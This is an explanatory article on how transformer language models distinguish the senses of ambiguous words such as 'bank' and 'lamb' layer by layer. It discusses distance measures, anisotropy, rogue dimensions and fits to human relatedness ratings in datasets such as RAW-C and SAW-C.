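# How transformer models separate the senses of an ambiguous word, layer by layer

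## Ambiguous words and the layers of a transformer

Lexical ambiguity occurs when one word form has more than one meaning. "Bank" can mean a financial institution or the side of a river, and "lamb" can mean an animal or its meat. Readers use the surrounding words to work out which meaning is intended, usually without noticing the ambiguity. Language models also have to separate these meanings, and nearly all current ones use a transformer, a type of neural network that turns each piece of a text into a vector (a long list of numbers) and then revises every vector in a series of steps called layers. Small models have about a dozen layers, and larger ones have several dozen. Researchers with access to a model's internal states can record the vectors after every layer, follow an ambiguous word through the network, and look for the layer where the vectors for its different meanings become distinct.

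### Two kinds of ambiguity

Linguists distinguish homonymy, where one word form has unrelated meanings, from polysemy, where the meanings are related. "Bat" is homonymous because the flying animal is unrelated to the wooden club, while "lamb" is polysemous because the meat comes from the animal. Trott and Bergen (2021), in *RAW-C*, a collection of English sentence pairs with human ratings, cite estimates that about 7% of English word forms are homonymous and as many as 84% are polysemous. They classified their own words by checking whether dictionaries list the two senses under one entry, as with "lamb", or under separate entries, as with "bat". The distinction is not always clear. Merriam-Webster and the Oxford English Dictionary disagreed about "drill" (the tool and the gruelling exercise), and neither separates a "thick novel" from a "best-selling novel", although the first is an object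 and the second is a work.

Ambiguous words make a good test because the form stays fixed while the meaning changes. The vectors for "lamb" and "mutton" would differ partly because they are different words, but any difference between the vectors for "lamb" in two sentences must come from the context. Trott and Bergen point out that only about 12% of the pairs in an older benchmark, the Stanford Contextual Word Similarity dataset, repeat the same word, so a system with one unchanging vector per word can still score quite well on it.

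Context also affects how people understand unambiguous words. "Runs" has the same dictionary sense in "the boy runs" and "the cheetah runs", yet most people picture different movements. A model's representations of two uses of the same sense will therefore also differ a little, so the difference between senses is informative only when compared with the difference within a sense. This is why Trott and Bergen wrote four sentences for each word, two per sense. For "bat", they used "fruit bat" and "furry bat" for the animal, and "wooden bat" and "baseball bat" for the club.

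### "Lamb" from token to output

*Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025) uses the pair "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb". The target word is "lamb", and "marinated" or "friendly" is the cue, the word that shows which sense is meant.

A tokenizer first cuts each sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up each token in a table with one row per vocabulary entry. That row is the input embedding, or layer 0. The lookup depends only on the token's identity, so "lamb" starts from the same row whether it means the animal or the meat, and that row combines whatever training has taught the model about both. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) gives some idea of what such a mixture contains. Liu and Han broke the vectors of GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model from OpenAI, into component directions and labelled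 the directions by hand. The embedding of "bank" scored high on directions with labels such as "Bank, Mortgage", "A Room or Place" and "Letter B", and the scores were identical at all four places where the word appeared in their test paragraph.

At this stage, a transformer treats homonyms like other words, giving each a single core representation that context then modifies. Grindrod (2024), in *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy*, finds this surprising because such an account is plausible for related senses, like those of "lamb", but the different meanings of "bank", or of "rock", have no common core.

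However, GPT-2 adds to the row a second vector that depends only on the token's position in the text, as *Language Modeling with Learned Meta-Tokens* (2025) describes. If the tokenizer splits "marinated" in two and leaves "friendly" whole, "lamb" comes one position later in the first sentence, so the two sums differ slightly for a reason unrelated to meaning.

From here on, every token position has a running vector, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, define it as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. A layer does not replace the vector; it adds to it. Write h(0) for the embedding and u(k) for what layer k adds, and the hidden state at layer ℓ is

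h(ℓ) = h(0) + u(1) + u(2) + … + u(ℓ)

Now subtract the friendly lamb (F) from the marinated lamb (M). Leaving position vectors aside, the shared embedding cancels:

h_M(ℓ) − h_F(ℓ) = [u_M(1) − u_F(1)] + … + [u_M(ℓ) − u_F(ℓ)]

Everything that distinguishes the two lambs lies in what the layers have added. (Some models, BERT among them, rescale the vector after each addition. The plain sum then no longer holds exactly, but identical inputs still give identical results, and the argument needs no more than that.)

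Each layer adds to the stream in two steps, attention and then a feed-forward step. Attention moves information between positions. A layer has several attention heads working in parallel, and each head multiplies every token's vector by learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update "lamb", the head compares the query of "lamb" with the keys of the tokens it may draw on, turns the results into weights that sum to one, and uses them to take a weighted sum of the values. In the notation of Elhage and colleagues, the result at position i is r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j, where A_ij is the weight that position i gives to position j and v_j is the value at j. The head then multiplies r_i by one more matrix to get what it adds to the stream.

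In the first layer, "lamb" has the same query in both sentences because its vector is still the same. "She", "liked" and "the" also supply the same keys and values, so only the cue, "friendly" or "marinated", can change the result for "lamb". It does this directly through its own value and indirectly through the attention weights, which must sum to one. If "friendly" gets less weight than "marinated" does, the other words in its sentence get more.

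The feed-forward step cannot begin the separation. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple non-linear function (in the plainest version, negative numbers become zero), multiplies by a second matrix, and adds the result to the stream. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states that this step processes each position independently. Two occurrences of "lamb" with identical vectors would therefore come out identical. Once attention has introduced a difference, the feed-forward step can enlarge it, shrink it or change its direction, and the next layer's attention then starts with different queries for the two occurrences.

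Vijayakumar, van Genabith and Ostermann (2024), in *Probing Context Localization of Polysemous Words in Pre-trained Language Model Sub-Layers*, measured these steps separately in BERT, a 12-layer model from Google. They took pairs of sentences that use a word in different senses and computed the cosine similarity of the word's two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. The average was 0.63 for the output of attention, 0.73 inside the feed-forward step and 0.86 for the layer's final output. That final output also had an average similarity of 0.52 to the word's input embedding. This pattern would be expected if attention adds the difference between the senses while the residual stream carries forward the input embedding they share. The figures come from different vector spaces, so they are only roughly comparable. The change from layer to layer also depended on the length of the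 sentence and the word's position.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final hidden state by an unembedding matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. In a model like GPT-2, the scores at "lamb" predict the next token. Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers, which goes straight from embedding to unembedding. Such a model can only use the current token to predict the next one, so it would make the same predictions after "lamb" for the marinated lamb and the friendly lamb.

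### Encoders and decoders

Transformers fall into two groups according to which tokens a word like "lamb" can draw on. In an encoder, such as BERT, each token can draw on words before and after it. In a decoder, such as GPT-2 or Llama, each token can draw only on itself and earlier words, because the model sets the attention weights for all later positions to zero. Decoders work this way because they predict text from left to right, and a token that could draw on the next one would already have access to the word the model is supposed to predict.

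In the two lamb sentences the cue comes before the ambiguous word, so both kinds of model can use it. In "The bank of the river", the cue comes after. A decoder's hidden state for "bank" at layer 1 depends only on "The" and "bank". At layer 2 it depends only on the layer-1 states at those two positions, and the same pattern holds at every later layer. Adding layers therefore allows more computation on "The bank" without giving access to "river". *Fantastic Semantics and Where to Find Them* (Liu, Kong and colleagues, 2024) compares this phrase with "the bank to save money". Both begin with "the bank", so the hidden states at "bank" are equal at every layer. *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* (2024) notes that whenever two sentences open with the same words, the states for the shared opening are identical by construction.

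In a decoder, the hidden state at a word cannot reflect the words after it, which is easy to overlook when two sentences open differently. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, compared "The bank of the river was muddy" with "I need to go to the bank to deposit money" in three decoders. The two hidden states at "bank" differ, but only because "The" precedes it in one sentence and "I need to go to the" precedes it in the other. The cues "river", "muddy" and "deposit" come later and cannot affect either state. A difference between two uses of a word in a decoder is therefore evidence of disambiguation only if the cues come before the word.

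Liu and Han's paragraph about banks illustrates how GPT-2 Small interprets a word using only the text up to that point. In "sitting on the grassy bank", the middle and later layers activate directions labelled "Water", "Crouch, Sit" and "Area, Field". The last bank in the paragraph is also a riverbank, "a bank of earth holding the river in place", but its strongest directions include "Financial" and "Investment". The words about earth and river come after "bank", so the model can't use them there, and the text just before had mentioned a bank with counters, accounts and vaults. This is one paragraph with hand-made labels, so it doesn't show how often such cases occur.

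A decoder can still use "river", because the hidden states at "river" and every later token can combine it with information from "bank". But this combination cannot appear in the hidden state of the target word, "bank", which is where most layer-by-layer studies look.

Researchers have dealt with cues that follow the ambiguous word in several ways. Rivière and Trott kept only the nouns from RAW-C, 504 of its 672 sentence pairs, because the cue for a noun precedes it ("marinated lamb") while the cue for a verb follows ("broke the promise"). In Spanish the modifier usually comes after the noun, as in *aceite de oliva* (olive oil) and *aceite de motor* (motor oil), so Rivière, Beatty-Martínez and Trott (2024) tested only encoders in *Evaluating Contextualized Representations of (Spanish) Ambiguous Words*. Liu and colleagues fed the decoder each sentence twice and took the hidden state from the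 second copy, which has the whole first copy to its left. They used Word-in-Context, a benchmark that tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, where guessing scores 50%. Repetition raised the score of Llama 2, a 32-layer decoder from Meta, from 63.6% to 68.1%, each measured at its best layer. Access to later cues probably explains much of that gain, but perhaps not all of it, because *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling* (2026) raises the possibility that repetition also gives the model more processing per token.

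When the tokenizer cuts the target word into several pieces, the word has no single hidden state, so researchers usually average the states of its pieces at each layer. Scott and colleagues instead looked for words that their models could represent as one token.

### Layer-wise trajectories and three meanings of "where"

A study of this kind takes two sentences that contain the target word, extracts the word's hidden state from each at every layer, and measures the distance between the two states. The measure is usually cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two vectors. A 12-layer model gives 12 values, or 13 if the researcher includes layer 0. A plot of these values against layer is called a layer-wise trajectory. The term also covers plots of how well each layer's distances fit a benchmark, such as human ratings of how related two uses of a word are.

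Models differ in depth, so layer 12 is the last layer of GPT-2 Small but an early one in Qwen2.5-32B, a 64-layer decoder from Alibaba. To compare models on a common axis, Rivière and colleagues use the layer depth ratio, which is the layer number divided by the total number of layers. A ratio of 0.5 means layer 6 in GPT-2 Small and layer 32 in Qwen2.5-32B. The ratio lines up the beginnings and ends of the models' curves, but two layers at the same ratio may not do similar work.

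Given such curves, a researcher might ask where in the network disambiguation happens. This question can mean at least three things. It can refer to the layers at which attention carries information from the cue into the target word's stream. It can refer to the layer at which an observer can most easily read the sense from the hidden state, whether with a distance, a trained classifier or a comparison with human ratings. Or it can refer to the layers at which the difference between the senses affects the model's output, which a researcher can establish only by altering a hidden state and observing how the prediction changes.

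The layer where a difference between senses first appears need not be the layer where it is easiest to measure. An early layer may encode the difference in a form that a given measure barely detects, and later layers may rework it until it is clear. In Pythia-410M, a 24-layer decoder, Rivière and Trott found that most of the heads with unusually strong attention to the cue were in early layers, many of them in layers 1 to 4, while the hidden states that best matched human ratings came from layer 24. The most readable layer can also depend on the measure used. In BETO, a 12-layer Spanish encoder, Rivière and colleagues found that distances at layer 6 best separated same-sense from different-sense pairs, whereas layer 12 fitted human ratings best, slightly ahead of layer 7.

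A model also doesn't necessarily use a difference that can be read from its hidden states. For this reason, Rivière and colleagues describe their analyses as correlational and recommend interventions as the next step. Scott and colleagues intervened by swapping hidden states between sentences. In all three of their decoders, swaps changed the predictions most in the late layers, even though the hidden states for a word's two uses were farthest apart in the middle layers.

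## Measuring the distance between two uses of a word at each layer

Whether two hidden states are far apart at a given layer depends on the measure of distance. Three measures are common, and each converts the target word's two vectors at that layer, called u and v below, into a single number.

### Cosine, angular and Euclidean measures

With θ as the angle between the vectors, the formula for cosine distance is:

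cosine distance = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|) = 1 − cos θ

Here u · v is the dot product (the sum of the products of matching entries), and |u| is the length of u. Because the formula divides by both lengths, cosine distance doesn't depend on the length of either vector.

It is also an uneven scale. When the cosine falls from 1.00 to 0.99, the angle opens by 8.1 degrees, but when it falls from 0.50 to 0.49, the angle opens by only 0.7 degrees. For this reason Ma, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Layer-wise Representations of English and Chinese Homonymy in Pre-trained Language Models*, worked with the angle itself:

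angular similarity = 90 − θ, with θ in degrees

Two vectors have an angular similarity of 90 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −90 if they are opposite. Like cosine similarity, this measure ignores vector length, and for a single pair it contains the same information. The two measures can lead to different conclusions after averaging over many pairs or subtracting one average from another, because equal differences in cosine don't correspond to equal differences in angle.

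Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between the tips of the two vectors, so it depends on length as well as angle:

|u − v| = √(|u|² + |v|² − 2 |u| |v| cos θ)

The Euclidean distance between two vectors of length r separated by an angle θ is 2r sin(θ/2). At an angle of 20 degrees, the distance is 3.47 for vectors of length 10 and 17.4 for vectors of length 50. A larger Euclidean distance can therefore mean a wider angle or just longer vectors.

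This matters because hidden states get longer with depth. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that the average length of ordinary tokens' vectors in decoders starts to rise at around 40% to 60% of the network's depth and rises sharply near the end. The Euclidean distance between two senses could therefore grow towards the output even if the angle between them stayed the same. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) got differently shaped curves from the same activations. Cosine similarity was high in early layers, lowest in the middle and somewhat higher again at the end, while a measure of the difference in size between activations rose steadily with depth.

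One remedy is to scale every vector to length one before taking the Euclidean distance. The squared distance is then 2 − 2 cos θ, as Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*. Euclidean distance therefore ranks pairs exactly as cosine distance does.

None of these measures accounts for where the layer places other words or other uses of the same word. Including them requires further comparisons.

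### Same-sense pairs

Suppose the uses of "lamb" in "friendly lamb" and "marinated lamb" have a cosine distance of 0.20 at some layer. If two uses of the animal sense in different sentences are also 0.20 apart, the change of sentence alone could account for the distance, so it isn't evidence that the layer separates the senses. If the two animal uses are only 0.05 apart, the layer separates the senses.

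In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) measured how similar a word's vectors were across sentences in BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo, an older network that is not a transformer. The words "the", "of" and "to" were among those whose vectors varied most, though they are not ambiguous in the way that "bank" is. Ethayarajh concluded that this variation comes more from the variety of a word's contexts than from its number of meanings, and that the models do not simply assign each word one of a few fixed sense vectors.

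The same-sense sentences also have to differ from one another about as much as the different-sense sentences do. If every sentence about the animal mentions a farm and a field, the animal uses may lie close together because of those repeated words.

### Anisotropy and the random-word baseline

The similarity between two uses of a word can also be compared with the similarity between unrelated words. Ethayarajh defined a word's self-similarity at a layer as the average cosine similarity between its vectors in different contexts. It would be 1 if context had no effect. A self-similarity of 0.95 indicates a small effect if random words have cosines near 0. But if random words have an average cosine of 0.99, the same value indicates a strong effect, because two uses of the word are less alike than two unrelated words.

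Hidden states are anisotropic, meaning that they tend to point in similar directions. In GPT-2, Ethayarajh found that randomly chosen words had an average cosine of about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, which then rose steeply to nearly 1 in the last layer. BERT's vectors also became more anisotropic with depth, although its second-to-last layer was more so than its last. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted each layer's random-word average from the self-similarity at that layer. The adjusted values fell with depth in all three models, which suggested that upper layers are more specific to context. Later work, described below, has weakened that conclusion.

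### The D-score

Ma and colleagues combined the two comparisons into one number, the disambiguation score or D-score. They had ten sentences for each of a word's two senses, which gives 100 different-sense pairs and 45 same-sense pairs per sense. At each layer, they averaged the angular similarity of the same-sense pairs (A_same) and of the different-sense pairs (A_diff).

They also computed two baselines by drawing random words other than the target, 30 times for each pair of sentences. B_same comes from pairs of sentences that use the target in the same sense, and B_diff from pairs that use it in different senses. The D-score is the difference between the two corrected similarities:

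D = (A_same − B_same) − (A_diff − B_diff)

For example, same-sense uses at one layer might have an average cosine of 0.90 and different-sense uses 0.80, with both random-word baselines at 0.50. If we treat each average as the cosine of a single pair, the angles are 25.8, 36.9 and 60 degrees, so the angular similarities are 64.2, 53.1 and 30. Subtracting the baseline leaves 34.2 for the same sense and 23.1 for different senses, so the D-score is about 11 degrees.

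The 30 dropped out of the result. Rearranging the formula shows why:

D = (A_same − A_diff) − (B_same − B_diff)

If the baselines are equal, they cancel, whether both are 0.50 or 0.95, and the D-score is the difference between the two average angles. The correction changes the score only when the baselines differ, which happens when sentences that share a sense also share vocabulary, topic or grammar. If random words from same-sense sentences had a cosine of 0.55 and those from different-sense sentences 0.50, the correction would lower the D-score in the example from 11.0 to 7.7 degrees, removing the part attributed to general similarity between the sentences.

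Ma and colleagues say the D-score ranges from 0 to 90, but the formula allows negative values. At layer 0, ignoring position vectors, all uses of the word have the same vector, so A_same equals A_diff. If the baselines differ as in the last example, the D-score is −3.4 degrees, even though the layer contains no information about sense.

The correction does not remove the effect of anisotropy on the size of the angles. Suppose all the vectors in the first example have the same length, and the layer adds the same component to each, perpendicular to the original vectors and three times as long. Every cosine c becomes (c + 9)/10. The same-sense cosine rises from 0.90 to 0.99, the different-sense cosine from 0.80 to 0.98 and the baselines from 0.50 to 0.95. The D-score drops from 11.0 to 3.4 degrees, but the difference u − v between any two uses does not change, because the common component cancels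 in the subtraction. A fall in the D-score from one layer to the next may therefore mean either that the senses have moved closer together or that all words have acquired a larger shared component.

A ratio is less sensitive to this problem. Marques, Heitmann and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation*, recommend the silhouette coefficient, which compares a use's average distance to its own group (a) with its average distance to the other group (b):

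s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

With the example's cosine distances, s is (0.20 − 0.10)/0.20, or 0.5. After the common component is added, s is (0.02 − 0.01)/0.02, still 0.5. The disadvantage is that a silhouette doesn't measure the absolute size of the gap, so a very small separation can score as well as a large one.

Marques and colleagues use the subject of a Wikipedia article as a stand-in for a word's sense, so they group uses of "current" in physics articles separately from those in economics articles. Any separation between the groups after layer 0 comes from context, as it does for "lamb", but context includes topic as well as sense. Uses of an unambiguous word like "increase" might also separate by subject, and the silhouette has no random-word baseline that would reveal this.

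### Rogue dimensions

Real models have something like the common component in the example. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, split the cosine into a sum of contributions, one from each dimension (entry) of the vectors. Dimension i contributes u_i v_i / (|u| |v|). They averaged these contributions over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia in four models, each with 12 layers and 768 dimensions.

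A few "rogue" dimensions accounted for most of the cosine similarity between random tokens. In GPT-2's last layer, the average similarity was 0.885, and three dimensions contributed 97% of it. In layer 11 of BERT, the average was 0.506, and a single dimension contributed 88%. The most extreme case was layer 11 of XLNet, another language model, where the average was 0.981 and one dimension contributed more than 99%.

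A rogue dimension with the same large value for every token would raise all cosines and compress the differences between them, as in the example above. But some rogue dimensions also vary a lot between tokens, so they affect which pairs look similar. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed the top dimension from layer 11 of BERT, the cosines computed from the other 767 dimensions explained less than 5% of the variance in the original cosines. Euclidean distance had the same weakness. Subtracting a baseline cannot correct this distortion, because the baseline is an average and the distortion differs from pair to pair.

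The rogue dimensions also seem to have little to do with meaning. They respond strongly to full stops and to the first position in the text. Timkey and van Schijndel set individual dimensions to zero and measured how much the models' predictions changed. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, the dimensions that dominated the cosine had almost no influence on the predictions. The mismatch between influence on the cosine and influence on the predictions was smaller in BERT.

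Their preferred remedy is to standardize each dimension by subtracting its mean over a corpus and dividing by its standard deviation, so that no dimension dominates because of its scale. They tested this by comparing the models' similarity scores with human ratings of word pairs from four datasets. Agreement was poor in the final layers with ordinary cosines. Standardizing the vectors improved it nearly everywhere except in BERT's early layers, and the later layers then did about as well as the middle ones or better. The decline near the output was largely a product of the measure, though earlier researchers had read it as a loss of word meaning.

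This test used ratings of different words out of context, and Timkey and van Schijndel averaged each word's vectors over hundreds of sentences, so it does not show that standardization would change a curve for the senses of one word in the same way. Their self-similarity result is closer to that case. After they removed five dimensions from each layer, self-similarity was high at every layer of every model, including the last layer of GPT-2, where two uses of a word had previously looked no more alike than two random words. The extreme context-specificity that Ethayarajh found there was thus mostly due to a handful of dimensions. Ma and colleagues subtract baselines but do not standardize, so rogue dimensions can still affect the angles they measure.

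### Anisotropy at different depths

Anisotropy varies from layer to layer, so it can distort the shape of a layer-wise trajectory as well as its height. In Timkey and van Schijndel's data, the average cosine similarity between random tokens in GPT-2 is 0.63 at layer 1, falls to 0.46 at layer 8 and reaches 0.89 at layer 12. In BERT it rises from 0.07 at layer 0 to 0.51 at layer 11, then drops to 0.37.

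A different definition of anisotropy gives a different profile. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2023), in *The Shape of Learning*, first subtracted the mean vector from all vectors at a layer and then asked how much of the remaining variation lies along a single direction:

anisotropy = σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σ_k²)

The σ values are the singular values of the matrix of vectors. Their squares give the variation along each of a set of perpendicular directions, with σ₁² the largest. By this measure, decoders, including GPT-2, were most anisotropic in the middle layers, while encoders had a flatter profile. GPT-2's cosine profile is nearly the reverse, with its lowest values in the middle layers.

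The two results are compatible because the definitions describe different properties. Vectors in a tight cluster far from the origin have an average cosine near 1, but they may be spread evenly in all directions once their mean is subtracted. Vectors that lie near a line through the origin, half on each side, have an average cosine near 0, but almost all their variation is in one direction.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues traced much of the mid-layer peak in decoders to the first token. In the models they studied, its vector becomes far longer than the others after the early layers, often by a factor of a thousand or more. They used the singular-value measure without subtracting the mean, and proved a lower bound for it. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector, R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others, and c = M/R. Then the anisotropy is at least (c + α)/(c + 1),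 where α, between 0 and 1, describes how closely the other vectors line up with the first.

If the first vector in a 100-token text has length 1,000 and the others have length 1, the anisotropy is at least 0.9999 even with α at 0, whatever directions the other 99 vectors point in. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also tested the cause directly in Llama 3 8B. When they removed what the first layer's feed-forward step adds to the first token, the giant vector did not form and the mid-layer compression disappeared.

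They divide a decoder's depth into three phases, and the giant vector is present from roughly 20% to 85% of the depth. Near the end, the other tokens' vectors grow and the imbalance shrinks. The mid-layer peak is therefore little help in comparing two uses of "bank" in the middle of a sentence, because the cosine between them does not include the first token. For studies of word senses, the more relevant baseline is the cosine between ordinary words, measured separately at each layer.

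### How much of the similarity comes from the word form

Two uses of "bank" share a word form as well as whatever their meanings have in common. To estimate how much each contributes, Ait Hou and Hwa compared four kinds of sentence pair, built mainly from 407 nouns and verbs in SemCor, a corpus in which people have labelled each word with its dictionary sense. The pairs contained the same word in the same sense (SL), the same word in different senses (PS), two synonyms (SYN) or two unrelated words (CL). With the average similarity of each kind, they defined the lexical contribution ratio:

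R_lex = (PS − SYN) / (SL − CL)

The ratio is positive when a shared form produces more similarity than a shared meaning. In all nine models the study tested, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, similarity was higher for one word in two senses (PS) than for synonyms (SYN). In the largest, Llama-2-70B, the average cosine was 0.117 for PS and 0.076 for SYN.

R_lex has to be converted to give the share of similarity that comes from form. If form adds F to the similarity of unrelated words, meaning adds G, and the two effects add up, then R_lex = (F − G)/(F + G), and form's share of the added similarity is (1 + R_lex)/2. An R_lex of 0 means that form and meaning contribute equally. Ait Hou and Hwa found little interaction between the two, so the conversion should be roughly right.

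Ait Hou and Hwa measured activations inside the feed-forward step, not the hidden states of the residual stream, although attention outputs showed the same ordering of the four kinds of pair. The table gives their values for three 12-layer models and counts the first transformer layer as layer 1, which they call layer 0. ELECTRA is an encoder trained to spot replaced words.

| Layer | GPT-2 | BERT | ELECTRA |
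|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.735 | 0.662 | 0.686 |
| 2 | 0.629 | 0.566 | 0.528 |
| 3 | 0.560 | 0.552 | 0.482 |
| 4 | 0.494 | 0.471 | 0.428 |
| 5 | 0.446 | 0.398 | 0.367 |
| 6 | 0.441 | 0.409 | 0.307 |
| 7 | 0.423 | 0.367 | 0.250 |
| 8 | 0.418 | 0.313 | 0.268 |
| 9 | 0.447 | 0.275 | 0.264 |
| 10 | 0.462 | 0.225 | 0.309 |
| 11 | 0.399 | 0.360 | 0.381 |
| 12 | 0.290 | 0.209 | 0.542 |

By the conversion above, the form's share in GPT-2 falls from about 87% at layer 1 to 65% at layer 12. In BERT it ends at about 60%.

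In Ait Hou and Hwa's figures, R_lex ends below its starting value in all four models and never reaches zero, but it does not fall steadily. Their text says that it decreases with depth in all models, yet in ELECTRA it reaches its minimum at layer 7 and then more than doubles. BERT's minimum is at layer 12, although the text places it at layer 10, and the value jumps to 0.360 between those two layers. In Llama-2-13B, which has 40 layers, R_lex starts at 0.911, falls to 0.262 by layer 11, rises to 0.476 at layer 21 and falls again to a minimum of 0.250 at layer 39.

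The level of R_lex also depends on the sentences used. When Ait Hou and Hwa repeated the analysis on 20 nouns in Wikipedia text, GPT-2's R_lex went from 0.98 to 0.57. They describe this as a close match to the SemCor result, but the final value is about twice as high as in SemCor. The evidence that the word form persists is stronger than the evidence for any particular percentage.

Rizwan and colleagues found a similar persistence in newer models, using vectors for whole sentences instead of single ambiguous words. They compared a sentence, a paraphrase of it, and a distractor that reuses most of its words but means something else. A layer passes if the sentence and its paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. In Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, failures became less common in later layers but never disappeared. Even models trained to place similar meanings close together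 often failed when the distractor changed only an attribute, such as a colour, or a relation between objects. These models were nearly perfect when it changed a named entity.

In a second experiment, Rizwan and colleagues trained a linear classifier at each layer to recover the input token from its hidden state. Accuracy was high in the earliest layers, lowest around the middle of the network, and partly recovered later before falling again near the output. Information about the word form is therefore weakest, or at least hardest to read with a linear classifier, in the middle layers. Performance on many tests of sentence meaning also stalled or dipped there, so the loss of form did not bring an immediate gain in meaning. If "bank" behaves like other tokens, the distance between its uses in different senses could grow in the middle layers partly because their hidden states share less information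 about the word form. The distance between uses in the same sense would then grow as well.

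## Finding the layer that best matches human judgments

The distance between two hidden states shows how far apart a layer places two uses of a word, but not whether that distance is sensible. One way to judge this is to compare the distances with human ratings. People consider some senses closely related and others unrelated, so researchers ask them to rate how related a word's meanings are in many pairs of sentences, then look for the layer whose distances follow the ratings most closely.

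### Collecting the ratings

Trott and Bergen built RAW-C from 112 English words, 84 nouns and 28 verbs, most of which came from earlier psychology experiments. Each word appears in four sentences, which form six pairs. The word has the same sense in two of these pairs and different senses in the other four, and there are 672 pairs in all. In most pairs the sentences differ by a single word, so little besides that word can explain a difference in the ratings.

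The raters were 77 students at UC San Diego. Each saw one pair for every word, with the target in bold, and rated how related its two uses were on a five-point scale from "totally unrelated" to "same meaning". Trott and Bergen coded the answers from 0 to 4. On the 1-to-5 scale of later studies, same-sense pairs averaged 4.46 and different-sense pairs 2.31.

Among the different-sense pairs, the median rating was 1 for homonyms and 3 for polysemous words. Ratings for polysemous words also varied a lot from word to word. The raters saw "pet chicken" and "roast chicken" as highly related, but "desperate act" and "magic act" as less related. A dictionary label of "same" or "different" does not capture these differences in degree.

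Rivière and colleagues made a Spanish counterpart, SAW-C, with 102 nouns and 812 sentence pairs. One noun, *aceite* (oil), appears in four sentences that begin *Compró el aceite de* ("he or she bought the oil for" or "of") and end with *oliva* (olive), *cocina* (kitchen), *motor* (engine) or *carro* (car). Olive oil and cooking oil share a sense, as do engine oil and car oil. The other four pairs combine the food sense with the lubricant sense.

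Rivière and colleagues recruited 139 people online and kept data from 131, nearly all from Mexico, Spain or Chile. They excluded people who failed an attention check, took far too long, barely agreed with the other raters or were not native speakers. Each participant rated about 81 pairs on a scale from 1 to 5, and each pair received at least 10 ratings and 13 on average. Same-sense pairs averaged 4.35 and different-sense pairs 2.11, close to the English figures. Average ratings from the three main countries correlated above 0.82, so regional differences in Spanish had a limited effect.

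### From ratings to a score for each layer

The main analysis of SAW-C used BETO, the 12-layer Spanish encoder. Rivière and colleagues computed the target noun's cosine distance for each of the 812 pairs at every layer, to compare with the pairs' average ratings.

At each layer, they fitted a straight line that predicts the rating from the distance:

predicted relatedness = a + b × cosine distance

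The slope b should be negative, because uses that are farther apart should seem less related. The quality of the fit is R², the share of the variance in the ratings that the line explains:

R² = 1 − Σ(y_i − ŷ_i)² / Σ(y_i − ȳ)²

Here y_i is the average human rating for pair i, ŷ_i is the line's prediction and ȳ is the mean of all the ratings. R² is 0 if the distances don't help predict the ratings and 1 if the line predicts every rating exactly. With a single predictor, it equals the square of the Pearson correlation.

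R² does not depend on the scale of the distances, because each layer has its own fitted line. The common component in the earlier example divides every cosine distance by ten. This changes the D-score, but it only makes the slope ten times steeper and leaves R² unchanged. Rogue dimensions can still affect R² if their values differ from pair to pair.

Rivière and colleagues also asked which layer best separates same-sense from different-sense pairs. For this they used logistic regression, which converts a distance into a probability that the pair shares a sense. They compared the layers by the Akaike information criterion, or AIC:

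AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

L is the probability that the fitted regression assigns to the actual same-or-different labels, and k is the number of fitted parameters, which penalizes complexity. A lower AIC is better. Every layer's regression has the same number of parameters, so the layer with the lowest AIC is the one whose distances make the correct labels most probable. Unlike R², AIC has no fixed scale, so it ranks the layers without showing how good the best one is.

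### The best layers of BETO

Layer 6 had the lowest AIC, and the gap between the average distances of same-sense and different-sense pairs also appeared largest there. For the human ratings, R² was highest at layer 12 (0.36), but it had already reached 0.35 at layer 7.

A difference of 0.01 is weak evidence that layer 12 fits best. If the 812 pairs were independent, an R² of this size would have a standard error of nearly 0.03. Two layers of one model share much of that error, so the comparison between them is more precise than that. But the pairs are not independent, because each noun appears in about eight of them, and this makes the comparison less precise. The safer conclusion is that BETO's fit to the ratings improves up to layer 7 and barely improves after that.

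The best layer may differ between the two analyses because they measure different things. The AIC depends only on the sense labels. R² also rises when a layer ranks the pairs within each group more as people do, for example by placing the two uses of "act" farther apart than the two uses of "chicken". Ratings and labels mostly agree. In RAW-C, Trott and Bergen correctly predicted whether a pair shared a sense in 87% of held-out cases, using only its average rating. Later layers of BETO could therefore match the gradations within groups better while separating the two groups slightly less well, although the two curves alone are not enough to show this.

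The scores also depended on punctuation. The models' distances explained more of the variance in the human ratings when Rivière and colleagues added a full stop to the sentences, even though the raters had seen them without one.

In a different task, a middle layer best matched human judgments. Gianolini, Paez and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Semantic Ambiguity in Large Language Models*, placed 48 ambiguous Spanish nouns in neutral sentences, each preceded by a short paragraph that suggested one meaning. For *palma* (palm), one paragraph was about the hand and another about Caribbean beaches. Participants then chose the meaning they had understood. Because the cue came first, the researchers could use a decoder, a 12-layer Spanish version of GPT-2 that they had retrained to treat whole words as tokens.

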